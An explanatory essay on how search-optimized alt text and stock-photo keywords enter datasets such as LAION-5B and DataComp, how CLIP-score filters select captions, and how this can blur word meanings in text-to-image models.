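# How search-optimized stock captions distort concept boundaries in text-to-image training data

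## How a web caption becomes a training label

Text-to-image models produce pictures from a written request, called the prompt. They learn what words look like from image-caption pairs, each made of an image and the text that a dataset stores with it. The best-known open collections of these pairs come from LAION, a German non-profit. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, trained it on parts of these collections. The captions come from web pages and were not written to train models. Some are commercial captions, meaning titles, keyword lists or descriptions written mainly to sell an image or a product, or to attract people who are searching for something. Writing a page's text so that it ranks higher in search results is called search engine optimization (SEO). A model that learns from commercial captions picks up the writers' habits along with the meanings of the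 words. For words about age, sex and violence, this matters for safety as well as picture quality, because safety filters often rely on the same words.

Web captions can contain text unrelated to their images. Metaphysic, a company that makes realistic AI-generated content, found a caption for concept art from the video game *Far Cry 4* that correctly includes the game's name and the term "concept art", but then adds furniture retail terms. Metaphysic believes the site that re-hosted the picture added them to attract some of the traffic from people shopping for furniture. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, 2023) shows a similar example from LAION, in which the caption for a photo of a Ducati motorcycle gives the year and model and then continues "Black Bedroom Furniture Sets. Home Design Ideas". The first half of that caption is decent training data,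 but the second half labels the motorcycle as bedroom furniture.

Metaphysic doubts that datasets contain enough captions of this sort to make a model generate a furniture showroom for the prompt "a mountain view", and that seems right for furniture. But if many sellers misuse a word in the same way, there could be enough such captions to change what a model generates for that word.

### What alt text is for

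The HTML tag that places an image on a web page can carry an "alt" attribute, short for alternative text. Screen readers read this text aloud or convert it to Braille for people who cannot see the image, and browsers can show it when the image fails to load. The *Images Tutorial* from W3C, which sets web standards, recommends wording the text to suit the image's purpose on the page. For example, the exact type of a bird may hardly matter on a website about parks but may matter a great deal on one about birds. If the image serves as a link or button, the text should describe what the link or button does, not what the image looks like. A purely decorative image should have empty alt text.

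Even a conscientious caption writer leaves things out and sometimes mentions things the image doesn't show. When Segalis and colleagues asked people to rate captions of 100 random images from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and completeness, the original alt text averaged 2.9.

W3C also lists search engine optimization among the benefits of alt text, because the text lets a search engine index an image. Google tells site owners that alt text is the most important attribute for giving information about an image. It combines the alt text with computer vision and the contents of the page to work out what the image is about. Site owners know that alt text that helps blind visitors can also bring in customers.

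Google's image guidance warns against keyword stuffing, which means adding repeated or irrelevant search terms. Its example is alt text for a photo of a puppy. The stuffed version has 28 words, including six breed names and a mention of cheap dog food. The single word "puppy" is listed as better, and "Dalmatian puppy playing fetch" as best. Under Google's spam policies, sites that break the rules may rank lower or be left out of the results.

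As a training label, the stuffed text attaches "wolfhound" and "pointer" to an animal that is probably neither. The one-word text is true, but a model cannot learn what a Dalmatian is from it. Google's penalty changes only where a page ranks, and Metaphysic points out that a program collecting pages for machine learning may not use search rank, so captions on demoted pages can still get into the training data.

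### From the crawl to the dataset

Few dataset builders crawl the web themselves. Common Crawl, an organization that has copied large parts of the public web since 2008, publishes a new snapshot about once a month. The August 2026 snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Common Crawl also publishes much smaller metadata files, in WAT format, which include the pages' image tags.

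Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they turned such files into the largest open dataset of its time:

1. Their software went through the WAT files and picked out every image tag with alt text. The alt text became the caption.
2. A language detector sorted the captions into English, other languages, and text without a recognizable language.
3. Roughly 300 cheap cloud machines downloaded the images from their original addresses.
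4. The software dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with images that looked malicious, oversized or redundant.
5. A match filter removed pairs whose caption did not seem to fit the image.

The last step cut about 50 billion images to just under 6 billion. Of the surviving pairs, 2.32 billion have English captions, 2.26 billion have captions in other languages, and 1.27 billion have captions with no clear language. In a sample of this last group, the LAION team often found products and places. They warn that these captions might include SEO keywords and product tags, but they don't estimate how many do. The problem also occurs in English captions, such as the Ducati one.

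The match filter uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for a text. During training, CLIP processes batches of 32,768 pairs and predicts which caption belongs to which image. Training adjusts both networks to increase the cosine similarity of true pairs, which measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction, and to decrease it for false pairings. Once trained, CLIP can score any image against any text, and a match filter keeps a pair only if its score exceeds a threshold.

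The score applies to the caption as a whole, so a caption that is half right can pass, as the Ducati caption did. CLIP also learned what words mean from web text, so if sellers across the web attach a word to a certain kind of picture, CLIP will presumably score that pairing as a good match. The filter therefore catches unusual errors better than common ones.

LAION withdrew the original dataset after the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 (Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2025, *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models*). LAION had removed 2,236 links, leaving about 5.5 billion pairs, and the captions are still raw alt text.

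### From the dataset to the model

The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on the English part of LAION-5B and on subsets of large or attractive images. Segalis and colleagues report that, for versions 1.2 to 1.4, the developers kept images that had a high aesthetic score, sufficient size, a low probability of a watermark, and a tag of "unlikely" for NSFW ("not safe for work", meaning probable sexual content). None of these criteria measures how well a caption matches its image.

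Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper on Google's Imagen model, describes such models as converting random noise into images by removing the noise step by step. During training, the software adds a random amount of noise to a captioned image, and the network has to predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. If the caption helps the network predict the noise, training strengthens that use of the caption. When a user later enters a prompt, the network starts with pure noise and removes it over perhaps 50 steps, using the prompt in place of a caption.

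This procedure cannot detect wrong captions. If "bedroom furniture" appears often enough in the captions of motorcycle photos, the model learns to treat those words as evidence that a noisy image contains a motorcycle.

### The concept boundary as a formula

What the network approximates is a probability distribution: given a text, how likely is each possible image to accompany it in the dataset? For a single word *w*, Bayes' rule splits this distribution into two factors:

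p(image | *w*) ∝ p(image) × p(*w* | image)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is how common the image is in the dataset, and the second is the probability that someone captioning the image uses the word *w*. Real prompts contain many words, which makes the calculation more complicated, but the same principle applies.

A concept boundary separates the images a model applies a word to from those it does not. In the formula, the boundary lies where the second factor falls from high to low, and caption writers set that factor. If they all described images carefully, it would be near 1 for every image that shows the thing and near 0 for the rest. But sellers have reason to use a word that attracts buyers even for images outside its ordinary meaning, an error called over-extension. They also have reason to leave out a correct word that does not attract buyers, which is called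 omission.

Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, offer a way to separate the two errors. They divide the second factor according to whether the thing is visible:

p(*w* | image) = p(*w* | visible) × p(visible | image) + p(*w* | not visible) × p(not visible | image)

Omission lowers p(*w* | visible), while over-extension raises p(*w* | not visible). Using MS COCO, a research dataset with human-written descriptions, Misra and colleagues compared the objects in each photo with those mentioned in its captions. The most frequently omitted object was mentioned only about half as often as it appeared. People also tend not to call bananas yellow, because bananas usually are. The researchers argue that a classifier trained directly on such labels learns to predict what a person would mention, whether or not that matches what is in the photo.

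The people who described the COCO photos left things out even though they had nothing to sell. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) found similar omissions in another set of research photos, whose captions named on average 2.7 of the about eight main objects in each image. Commercial motives probably change which words are left out and how often captions include words that don't fit the image.

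Figures on both errors are available for LAION, though they cover web captions in general. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found counting words in 8.8% of its English captions. After checking a sample of 100 by hand, they estimated that the image actually showed the stated count in 1.7% of captions, or fewer than one in five of the matches. Some of the other matches will be harmless, since a text search also catches words used in other senses. An estimated 0.1% of captions actually used terms for spatial relations, such as "left of", although almost any photo with two objects in it has a left and a right. The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%. Kamath and colleagues also found that larger datasets and larger models did not make up for such gaps, because people keep leaving out the same things.

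Suppose 500 of 10,000 photos show a beach. Sellers write "beach" in the captions for 400 of these and for 600 photos of other things, such as hotel rooms and sandals.

| | Caption has "beach" | Caption lacks "beach" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo shows a beach | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Photo shows no beach | 600 | 8,900 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The 600 photos captioned "beach" that don't show one are cases of over-extension, and the 100 beach photos whose captions leave out the word are cases of omission. Only 40% of the photos captioned "beach" show a beach, so a model that reproduced this dataset perfectly would draw a beach for four in ten "beach" prompts.

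The same table describes a caption-based filter, which uses only the text to decide which pairs to remove. Suppose it removes every pair whose caption contains the word "beach". Its true positive rate, the share of target images it catches, is 400 out of 500, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of other images it wrongly flags, is 600 out of 9,500, or about 6%. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are targets, is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Precision falls sharply when the target is rarer. If there were 50 beach photos instead of 500 and both rates stayed the same, the filter would flag about 670 photos, of which 40 would be beach photos, a precision of 6%.

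*Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that sampling from the plain distribution tends to give vague results, so diffusion models of every variety use some form of guidance. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced a method in which the training software hides the caption in a fraction of cases, so the network learns to predict the noise both with and without text. At generation time, the software exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. In the formula, this raises p(*w* | image) to a power greater than 1, which gives extra weight to the factor that caption writers control.

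Whether that helps depends on where the 600 stray captions fall. If they scatter evenly over the 9,500 other photos, each of those has only a 6% chance of having "beach" in its caption, and squaring the factor raises the share of beaches from 40% to 89%. But if all 600 are hotel rooms, and sellers write "beach" on every hotel room in the collection, a hotel room is more likely than a beach to have the word in its caption, and squaring lowers the share of beaches to 35%. With a power of 7.5, a setting that Segalis and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion, the share drops to about 14%. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, showed that two standard sampling methods do not produce exactly this sharpened distribution.

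## Who writes stock and shop captions, and why

Stock agencies sell licenses to use photos, illustrations and videos supplied by photographers and artists known as contributors. The contributor writes a title and keywords for each file, and the agency's search engine compares them with what customers type. At Getty Images, which also runs iStock, contributors earn 15% to 45% of the price of each license, and prices range from under a dollar to several hundred dollars. A photo that nobody finds earns nothing, so contributors have good reason to enter every word a buyer might type, although the agencies' rules and reviewers limit this.

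### Limits, order and spam

Contributors once had more freedom in choosing keywords. Struck (2009), in *new wave keywording*, recalled giving many early images more than 70 keywords, covering every detail in the photo, then synonyms, then concepts. Shutterstock allowed at most 50, iStock rejected most of Struck's first batches because of their keywords, and Veer suggested cutting the lists to 15 or 20 terms.

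The limits have changed little since. Shutterstock's *Content Publishing Standards* requires 7 to 50 keywords per file and a title written as a factual sentence. Shutterstock rejects files whose text does not relate to the subject, and it bans brand names from the text accompanying images for commercial use. Adobe's *Tips for effective titles and keywords*, updated in September 2026, sets a maximum of 49 keywords and recommends titles under 70 characters. The first ten keywords have the most influence on where a file appears in Adobe Stock's search results.

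Adobe asks contributors to put the keywords most relevant to the picture first, but it also advises them to "think like a buyer", and the words buyers search for can differ from the ones that best fit the picture. Bonapart, a stock contributor who founded Cyberstock, sells software that looks up how often people search for each keyword and moves the most valuable ones into the top ten.

All the large agencies fight spam in some form. The picture agency fotoLibra, in *Carrots, Tigers, Potatoes and Lions*, complained about photographers who add irrelevant keywords hoping to rise in the rankings. Shutterstock's *How Are Keyword and Title Spamming Defined?* prohibits both irrelevant terms and repetition, such as "car ride, car road, car drive". The bad examples in Shutterstock's *Description and Keyword Best Practices* include a pattern with a Shiba Inu dog whose keywords include "cats", "doctor"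 and "Husky". Contributors who keep spamming risk their accounts.

A stock reviewer who did the job properly would reject the keyword "bedroom furniture" on a photo of a motorcycle. But Shutterstock allows looser connections. Its keywords may relate to the picture "either literally or figuratively", and it encourages contributors to add feelings, concepts "or even associations". For a photo of tulips, it suggests "beauty", "spring" and "fresh" alongside "yellow" and "tulip". These keywords help a customer who needs a picture for an advertisement about freshness. A model trained on them would learn, among other things, to associate the word "fresh" with images of tulips.

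Some agencies reduce the need for long keyword lists with a controlled vocabulary, a fixed set of approved terms. According to *How to keyword for Getty Images* (2026), a guide from the software vendor PixTagger, Getty matches every keyword against one master list. Stocksy, another agency with such a vocabulary, says that when a contributor enters "business" and picks a definition, its search engine also finds the file for "occupation", "job", "career" and "employment". Stocksy therefore tells contributors to leave synonyms out. It also says that their most common mistake is stretching the concepts a picture expresses, such as adding the keyword "grandmother" to a portrait of an older woman alone.

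This is much closer to what a model needs, but only if the developer gets the contributor's own list, because the expanded list adds all the synonyms back.

Contributors don't always choose the keywords themselves. Adobe's *Stock Keywording Tips* (2016) described a tool that generated five keywords for a new upload from visually similar images already in the collection. Adobe still offers automatic suggestions, and Stocksy has a similar tool, which it warns is not always accurate. Contributors can delete bad suggestions, but if they don't, a tool that borrows keywords from similar images will presumably copy old mistakes to new files.

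### Words for people

Agencies are more careful with words that describe people. Adobe's *Artist Field Guide* (2021), published about a year before LAION-5B, recommends keywords for gender, age and ethnicity. Its "teen" category covers ages 13 to 19, so it includes some adults, while "young" adults are 20 to 29 and "senior" begins at 65. Adobe wants contributors to get these facts from the model release, the form in which the person in the photo agrees to its use, or from the model. Shutterstock tells contributors not to guess and to ask the model if necessary. Stocksy adds age, ethnicity and gender itself, using the release, so contributors should not enter them. Getty Images may collect a model's ethnic origin and sexual orientation, depending on the release, and use them in keywords.

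A signed form is better evidence than a stranger's guess from a photo, but some of the facts it records are not visible in the picture. If a model learns the word "lesbian" from truthfully labeled stock photos, it can only learn how stock photographers stage lesbian couples. Shutterstock's *Why was my content rejected for Inappropriate Representation?* presents as acceptable a listing that shows a lesbian couple taking a selfie. Its title describes the scene and then ends with "LGBT concept" for customers who need a picture on that theme.

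Demand also affects which groups contributors photograph and name. In *Diversity in Beauty for Pride Month*, Shutterstock told contributors that customers were searching particularly for Black, Japanese, Southeast Asian and Hispanic models in the beauty category. In a brief on wellness, it recommended adding the models' race or ethnicity to the text, along with the campaign keyword "sstkWellness", which means nothing outside the agency. If contributors name ethnicity mainly when buyers ask for it, they will leave it out of the text for many other photos where it applies. This is a guess about contributors' habits, and the briefs don't establish it.

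The agencies' rules on sexual words are strict. Shutterstock's *How can I maximize my visibility?* bans sexually explicit keywords and some combinations of words that are acceptable on their own, such as "teen" and "sexy". Adobe's 2021 guide discourages "sensual", "cute" and "beautiful" on the grounds that adjectives should be descriptive, not subjective. These rules make it less likely that the large agencies are a major source of sexual words on ordinary photos, but they don't show how well reviewers enforce them.

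The keyword "girl" is harder to judge. Another of Shutterstock's acceptable listings, a portrait of a young woman athlete, has both "adult" and "girl" as keywords. Many English speakers use "girl" that way, so it is hardly an error. But a filter that treats "girl" as a sign of a child would flag this photo, and a model trained on many such listings would place the boundary of "girl" well into adulthood.

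### One listing, word by word

Shutterstock publishes a few real listings as examples for contributors. One is titled "Smiling young African American couple holding cups and looking away at home" and has 33 keywords, which fall roughly into four groups.

| Purpose | Keywords | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Visible content | at home, beverage, blanket, casual, couple, cups, drink, holding, indoors, mugs, people, smile | 12 |
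| Mood or abstract idea | attractive, beautiful, handsome, happy, love, relationship, together | 7 |
| Model demographics | african american, black man, black woman, female, male, man, woman, young adults | 8 |
| Search bait | boyfriend, coffee, girlfriend, husband, tea, wife | 6 |

"Search bait" is a harsh name for six words that Shutterstock approves of, and some of the other choices are debatable too. "Together" could count as visible, and one cup might hold coffee and the other tea. But the man is unlikely to be both the woman's husband and her boyfriend. The contributor apparently entered both terms because some customers search for one and some for the other. Stocksy would not allow this, because it asks for the most accurate term for each partner and "not all possible terms".

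The extra words do little harm in search, because a customer who wants a picture of a husband will be happy with this man whether or not he is married. They do more harm when a model is trained on the captions. If contributors put "husband" and "boyfriend" on every picture of a couple, both words become equally probable for all those pictures, and the boundary between them disappears. A wedding ring would no longer help to predict which word is in the caption. This follows from the formula for concept boundaries, but it assumes that the habit is widespread, and one approved listing is not enough evidence of that.

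Mood words may cause a different problem. "Love" has no definite appearance, so a model can only associate it with whatever tends to appear in photos tagged with that word. Metaphysic prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 with corporate slogans and found that these abstract phrases were tied to very specific material, probably because nothing else in the training data was as strongly associated with them. It tried only a handful of prompts, and the effect on common mood words is likely to be more diffuse because they appear more often than slogans.

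Under Adobe's 2021 guide, contributors should always add both "no people" and "nobody" to a picture of an object with no one in it, which lets customers search for empty scenes. But a model that handles negation badly would learn to associate the word "people" with cups and armchairs.

Whether these keywords reach a training set depends on how its makers collect text. LAION used only alt text. Adobe turns a file's title into part of its web address, and tells contributors in its *Keyword tutorial* that their description helps search engines understand the content. Agencies probably also use titles as alt text for their preview images. If so, LAION's captions for stock images are mostly titles, while a developer who licenses a whole library can also get the keywords.

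Titles and keywords leave out different things. In all seven sample listings for photos of people in Adobe's 2021 guide, the keywords give the models' ethnicity but the title doesn't. One photo is titled "Two women in office", and only its keywords mention the wheelchair in it. A dataset of titles would have fewer loosely applied terms than a dataset of keywords, but it would teach a model less about what wheelchairs look like.

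### Shops and sharing sites

Online shops have no reviewers checking each caption. They write for customers already on the site and for search engines that might bring more. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024), a paper on training image models cheaply, includes a typical example from *cifar-captions*, a small research dataset of image-caption pairs. The caption of one photo ends "Legacy Power Wagon Extended Conversion - Build Your Own Image 17". A captioning model described the same photo as a red truck with a flat bed on a dirt road. The shop's caption leaves out the color, the flat bed and the road, presumably because customers can see them. "Image 17" looks like a position in the shop's gallery. The shop's caption does name the exact model of truck, which the machine's description lacks.

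Shops supply a large number of such pairs. Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, counted which websites the pairs in LAION-5B came from. Three stood out, and each produces its alt text in its own way:

- Pinterest, where people collect and share pictures, accounts for nearly 155 million pairs, or about one in forty. The site generates the captions on its pages from the alt text, so users learned to write it before posting an image.
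- Shopify, whose software runs online shops, accounts for 140 million, or 2.4%. Its users often care about their Google ranking and write alt text with SEO in mind.
- SlidePlayer, a site for sharing PowerPoint presentations, accounts for 72 million. It seems to fill in the alt text automatically with the words on the slides.

Buschek and Thorp conclude that LAION-5B reflects less how humans see the world than "how search engines see the world". Part of their argument is that the collection favors people with something to sell. Fewer than 40% of images on the web have alt text, and LAION could use only those that do. A shop can gain customers by adding alt text, while a hobbyist who posts holiday photos gains little. The other part of their argument is about what sellers write. One caption they show, "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear", consists of a product name and a shop name.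 It may be correct, but it serves to match a search query more than to describe the picture.

I would expect the conclusion to hold for shops, but the counts alone don't carry it for the dataset as a whole.

Shopify, SlidePlayer and Pinterest together supply about 6% of LAION-5B. Only Shopify's captions are clearly written for search engines. SlidePlayer copies its text from slides, and Pinterest users write captions for other people to read. Buschek and Thorp did not measure how many Shopify captions contain words that don't fit the image. Their study documents where many of the captions come from and plausibly explains the motives behind them, but the effect on a model's concept boundaries is an inference from those findings.

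### The case for stock captions

Stock text looks good by comparison. A contributor writes it for one picture, a reviewer can reject it, and facts about the people pictured often come from the people themselves. Agencies have also spent money on improving it. *Using controlled vocabularies to organise digital images for improved search results* (Pool and Horan, 2016) draws on experience at the agency Corbis, where Pool's work included crowdsourcing campaigns to improve search keywords. Even Buschek and Thorp's example of alt text that does describe its image, "Garden center worker selling potted flower", reads like a stock title.

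Nicolas Müller, a research scientist at Germany's Fraunhofer AISEC and co-author of a paper on finding mislabeled data, suggested to Metaphysic that developers could pay for high-quality data such as stock photos. Müller expected these to be expensive but better than images crawled from the web. Hiring people to write captions is also expensive. Metaphysic calculated that captioning 2.3 billion images at one cent each would cost $23 million. Stock photos already come with captions, which contributors wrote in the hope of selling their images.

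Müller also doubted that mislabeled data is a huge problem for generative models, and worried more about shortcuts, in which a system relies on a coincidental pattern in its data. In one popular audio dataset, Müller's team found that the length of the silence at the start of a recording largely predicted its label. Buying stock photos would not necessarily prevent shortcuts, because stock photographers stage the same themes in similar ways that sell. A model could learn the staging instead of the concept, even if the captions are accurate.

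The argument for training on stock titles is strong if the alternative is raw alt text from shops. It is weaker for keyword lists, where the agencies' rules allow figurative words and competing guesses. Müller was also judging what "could" work, without testing models trained on each kind of text.

### Models trained on licensed stock

The best-documented case is Firefly, Adobe's family of image and video models. Adobe trained the first commercial version on Adobe Stock images, openly licensed content, and works whose copyright has expired. For a later version, Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the EU's AI Act requires, reports more than 1 billion images, including commercially licensed images, public datasets, and synthetic images from Adobe's own models. Adobe did not use web crawlers, but it searched sites such as Flickr for public-domain works.

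Adobe does not explain in that summary where the captions came from. It may have trained Firefly on the contributors' titles and keywords, replaced them with machine-written descriptions, or mixed the two. Licensing a picture doesn't determine which words the model learns from. The known facts about Firefly therefore don't show whether stock keywords have shifted its concept boundaries.

Contributors cannot opt their Adobe Stock files out of training, but Adobe pays them a yearly bonus. The 2026 payment depended on the files that Adobe considered for training and on how many licenses those files had sold over the same twelve months. Under this formula, accurate text earns a contributor more only if it also increases sales, so the old incentives remain.

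Stock libraries now also contain images generated by other companies' models. Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training its 'ethical AI'* reported that some had ended up in Firefly's training data. Adobe replied that AI-generated images were a very small subset of Adobe Stock and that it moderates every submission. A critic quoted by Creative Bloq objected that many of these images had artists' names in their metadata. Sellers may have copied the names from their prompts. If Adobe used that text in training, Firefly would have learned an artist's name partly from pictures the artist never made. Adobe now tells contributors to keep artists' names out of titles.

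Agencies disagree about whether to accept AI-generated images. Getty Images and iStock refuse them, while Adobe Stock accepts them under its own guidelines. Eezy has contributors tick a box for AI-generated files, and its system then marks them. Eezy forbids contributors to put "AI" in the keywords because the mark makes the word redundant. That works for customers browsing the site, but a dataset builder who copies the image and its keywords without the mark gets a synthetic image whose caption doesn't indicate that it is AI-generated.

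## How the LAION and DataComp filters select captions

Most image-caption pairs on the web never reach a training set, and a model learns only from the captions that pass the match filter. Sellers word the captions, and the filter then changes how common each wording is.

The filter's score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image, **v**, and its vector for the caption, **t**:

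cos(**v**, **t**) = (**v** · **t**) / (|**v**| |**t**|)

The scale runs from −1 to 1, but even excellent matches score far below 1. Buschek and Thorp found only 22,645 images in LAION-5B with a score above 0.5.

| Dataset | Threshold | How its makers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.3 | People inspected examples |
| LAION-5B, English captions | 0.28 | Tests on benchmarks such as ImageNet |
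| LAION-5B, other captions | 0.26 | Tests on benchmarks such as ImageNet |
| DataComp, filtered by CLIP score | 0.281 or 0.243, depending on the version of CLIP | Keeps the top 30% of pairs |

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduces a research competition in building datasets. Its raw material is CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images with alt text from Common Crawl. The organizers fix the training code and the computing budget, so entrants to the filtering track compete only on which image-text pairs they select.

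The share of pairs that a similarity threshold keeps depends on the CLIP model and the pool. The top 30% of CommonPool starts at a score of 0.281 with a small version of CLIP and at 0.243 with a larger one. LAION used the small version with almost the same threshold for English, but kept only about a tenth of its pairs, presumably because the two teams had cleaned their pools differently beforehand.

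Small changes to the threshold also have a large effect on the dataset's size. Buschek and Thorp calculated that 16% of the pairs in LAION-5B score within 0.01 of the threshold. Raising LAION's thresholds by that much would have removed 937 million pairs.

*LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) lists only two other rules for text, a five-character minimum and the removal of duplicates. Google's stuffed puppy caption would satisfy both. In the later paper on LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues expected a larger CLIP model to filter better than the small one they had used.

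Gadre and colleagues' best filter raised a model's accuracy on ImageNet, the object-recognition test they chose as a measure, by 6.9 percentage points over training on the whole pool. Captions that name the main object help a model do well on this test, but the test would not detect whether the same caption wrongly calls someone a "husband".

The formula for concept boundaries can take the filter into account. Among the surviving pairs, the probability that the caption of an image contains the word *w* is:

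p(*w* | image, kept) = p(*w* | image) × p(kept | image, *w*) / p(kept | image)

The fraction at the end is above 1 if the word improves a pair's chance of passing the filter. In the earlier example, 400 beach photos and 600 other photos had "beach" in their captions. If the filter keeps half of the 400 and a tenth of the 600, the share of beaches among the "beach" pairs rises from 40% to 77%, as intended. But suppose the 600 are all photos of hotel rooms, and CLIP has learned from the web to associate "beach" with hotel rooms. The filter might then keep 40% of them, and the share of beaches would rise only to 45%.

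### When a false word raises the score

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, tested CLIP on a well-known portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption calling it a "portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, while one describing a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit with the American flag" scored 0.31. LAION-400M's filter removes pairs that score below 0.3, so it would delete the accurate caption and keep the false one.

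Birhane and colleagues blame gender bias in CLIP. That may be part of it, but the second caption also mentions the smile and the orange jumpsuit, both of which are in the picture. To isolate the effect of "housewife", one would have to change only that word. The example is better evidence that accurate details can get a caption past the threshold even when one of its words is false.

Their other example has a similar weakness. For Barack Obama's official portrait, a caption plainly describing him as a former president scored below 0.3, while one calling him the "first ever illegal president of the United States born in Kenya" scored above 0.3. The false caption is longer and more specific, and CLIP's training data probably included the conspiracy theory alongside images of Obama's face. Birhane and colleagues call these corner cases and stress how easy they were to produce. They also cite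 several reasonably accurate captions from a demonstration by CLIP's developers that score below 0.3.

Five years later, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested this more systematically in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*. They took short, correct descriptions of photos and added one plausible but false detail to each. For a picture of elephants near a log, for example, "log" became "log and zebras". They checked all 1,437 comparisons by hand. CLIP gave the correct description the higher score in only 34% of cases on photos from MS COCO and 36% on a set of web images, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a false statement about how two things relate was even more likely to raise the score than adding a false object. The default CLIP model in these tests was the same size as the one in LAION's filter.

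Kargi and colleagues attribute the problem to CLIP's training, which matches whole captions to images and does little to train the model to check each part. Caption length may also explain some of the effect, since many of the correct descriptions were bare noun phrases and CLIP learned from fuller captions.

A simplified calculation shows why the added detail has to be plausible. Suppose the vector of a caption is just the sum of the vectors of its two halves, each of length 1. If the halves have a similarity of *a* and *b* to the image, and *c* to each other, the whole caption scores:

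(*a* + *b*) / √(2 + 2*c*)

If *c* is 0.6 and the correct half scores 0.30, adding a false phrase that scores 0.25 by itself raises the total to 0.31. Adding one that scores 0.15 lowers it to 0.25, below LAION's threshold for English. CLIP's text network does more than add vectors, so these numbers are only an illustration. If CLIP behaves similarly, "husband" would not lower the score of a photo of an unmarried couple, but "bedroom furniture" would lower the score of a photo of a motorcycle. The Ducati caption still passed the filter, perhaps because the make and model matched the picture so well that the score stayed above the threshold.

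On average, the score is still a fair guide to caption quality. *CLIPScore* (2021) compared it with human ratings of alt text from Twitter, some written by users and some by machines, and found a rank correlation of 48.4, where 100 is perfect agreement.

No study appears to have measured whether stuffed captions pass the filter more easily than plain ones, using real commercial captions. The results of Kargi and colleagues make it likely that one or two extra words help if they suit the scene, such as "coffee" and "tea" on a photo of people holding cups. They are much weaker evidence about a list of 40 keywords, or about terms with no connection to the picture. Keyword lists can pass, though. One of the pairs that Gadre and colleagues show from the top 30% of CommonPool has a caption beginning "Sacred Geometry Egg Of Life, Sacred Geometry Symbols". Scoring a few thousand stock photos with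 their titles alone, then again with the keywords added, would test the effect directly and take little compute.

### Captions printed in the picture

A pair can also score well because the caption appears in the image as text. Buschek and Thorp found that most pairs in LAION-5B with scores above 0.46 were of this kind. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) sorted images into clusters and found that, in most clusters, images containing text scored higher than images without it.

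*The Devil is in the Details* (2023) notes that an image can get a very high CLIP score even if the words printed in it are unrelated to what the picture means. It proposes mirroring the image before scoring it. CLIP never saw mirrored images in training, so it reads reversed lettering badly but still recognizes the objects.

This quirk probably favors shops. Packaging, book covers and sale banners all have text on them, and sellers repeat the product name in the alt text. The match between the text in the image and the alt text could get the whole caption past the threshold, including any search terms. SlidePlayer's captions, apparently copied from the slides, must benefit even more.

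### Which websites pass

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited the filter on the 12.8-million-pair version of CommonPool. They used the larger CLIP model and a threshold of 0.243, which left 3.84 million pairs. They compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that survive. The average is 30% by design, so the filter favors any group with a higher rate.

To compare types of website, the team looked up a random sample of 100,000 sites in a database from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The sites classified in the database supplied roughly 400,000 pairs. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above photography sites in second place. Even if photography sites passed only at the average rate, stock sites would pass at about 50%, which would increase their share of the dataset by two-thirds. But stock sites made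 up a small share of the pool before filtering, and online shops were far more common.

Hong and colleagues also ranked individual sites with at least 10,000 pairs. Most of the top 20 were stock agencies or online shops. The top 20 also included Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets, perhaps because worksheets are full of text. Pinterest and WordPress supply many pairs but did not reach the top 20.

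Language probably explains some of the stock sites' advantage. CLIP learned mainly from English, and English captions passed at 48%, well above the average for the pool. If stock sites have mostly English captions, comparing them with the whole pool overstates how much the filter favors stock photos for reasons other than language. Hong and colleagues repeated their regional comparisons on English text alone but report no such check for the website categories.

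The remaining advantage has at least two possible explanations. Stock titles may be good descriptions, since agencies require factual titles and reject irrelevant ones. Or CLIP may give higher scores to text that resembles its training data, which could have included many stock captions. Hong and colleagues find this plausible but cannot check it, because OpenAI has not released the data. Either explanation could hold even if search terms don't help a caption pass, so the audit is only weak evidence about keyword stuffing, though it is good evidence that the filter gives commercial sites more weight.

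### Which people pass

CommonPool has no information about the people in its images, so Hong and colleagues had to infer it. They searched the captions for words such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "woman", and they ran Amazon's face analysis software on 100,000 images. About 11,000 of the images contained exactly one face, and the software predicted that person's gender and age.

Captions containing words for LGBTQ+ people passed the filter much less often than captions containing other identity words. Hong and colleagues do not establish why. One likely reason is that sexual orientation is usually not visible in a photo, so the word "lesbian" does little to improve the match between a portrait and its caption, even when it is accurate. A stock title that correctly identifies a couple as lesbian might then be less likely to pass than one that just says "two women", and the filter would add to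 the omission of such words by removing captions that use them correctly.

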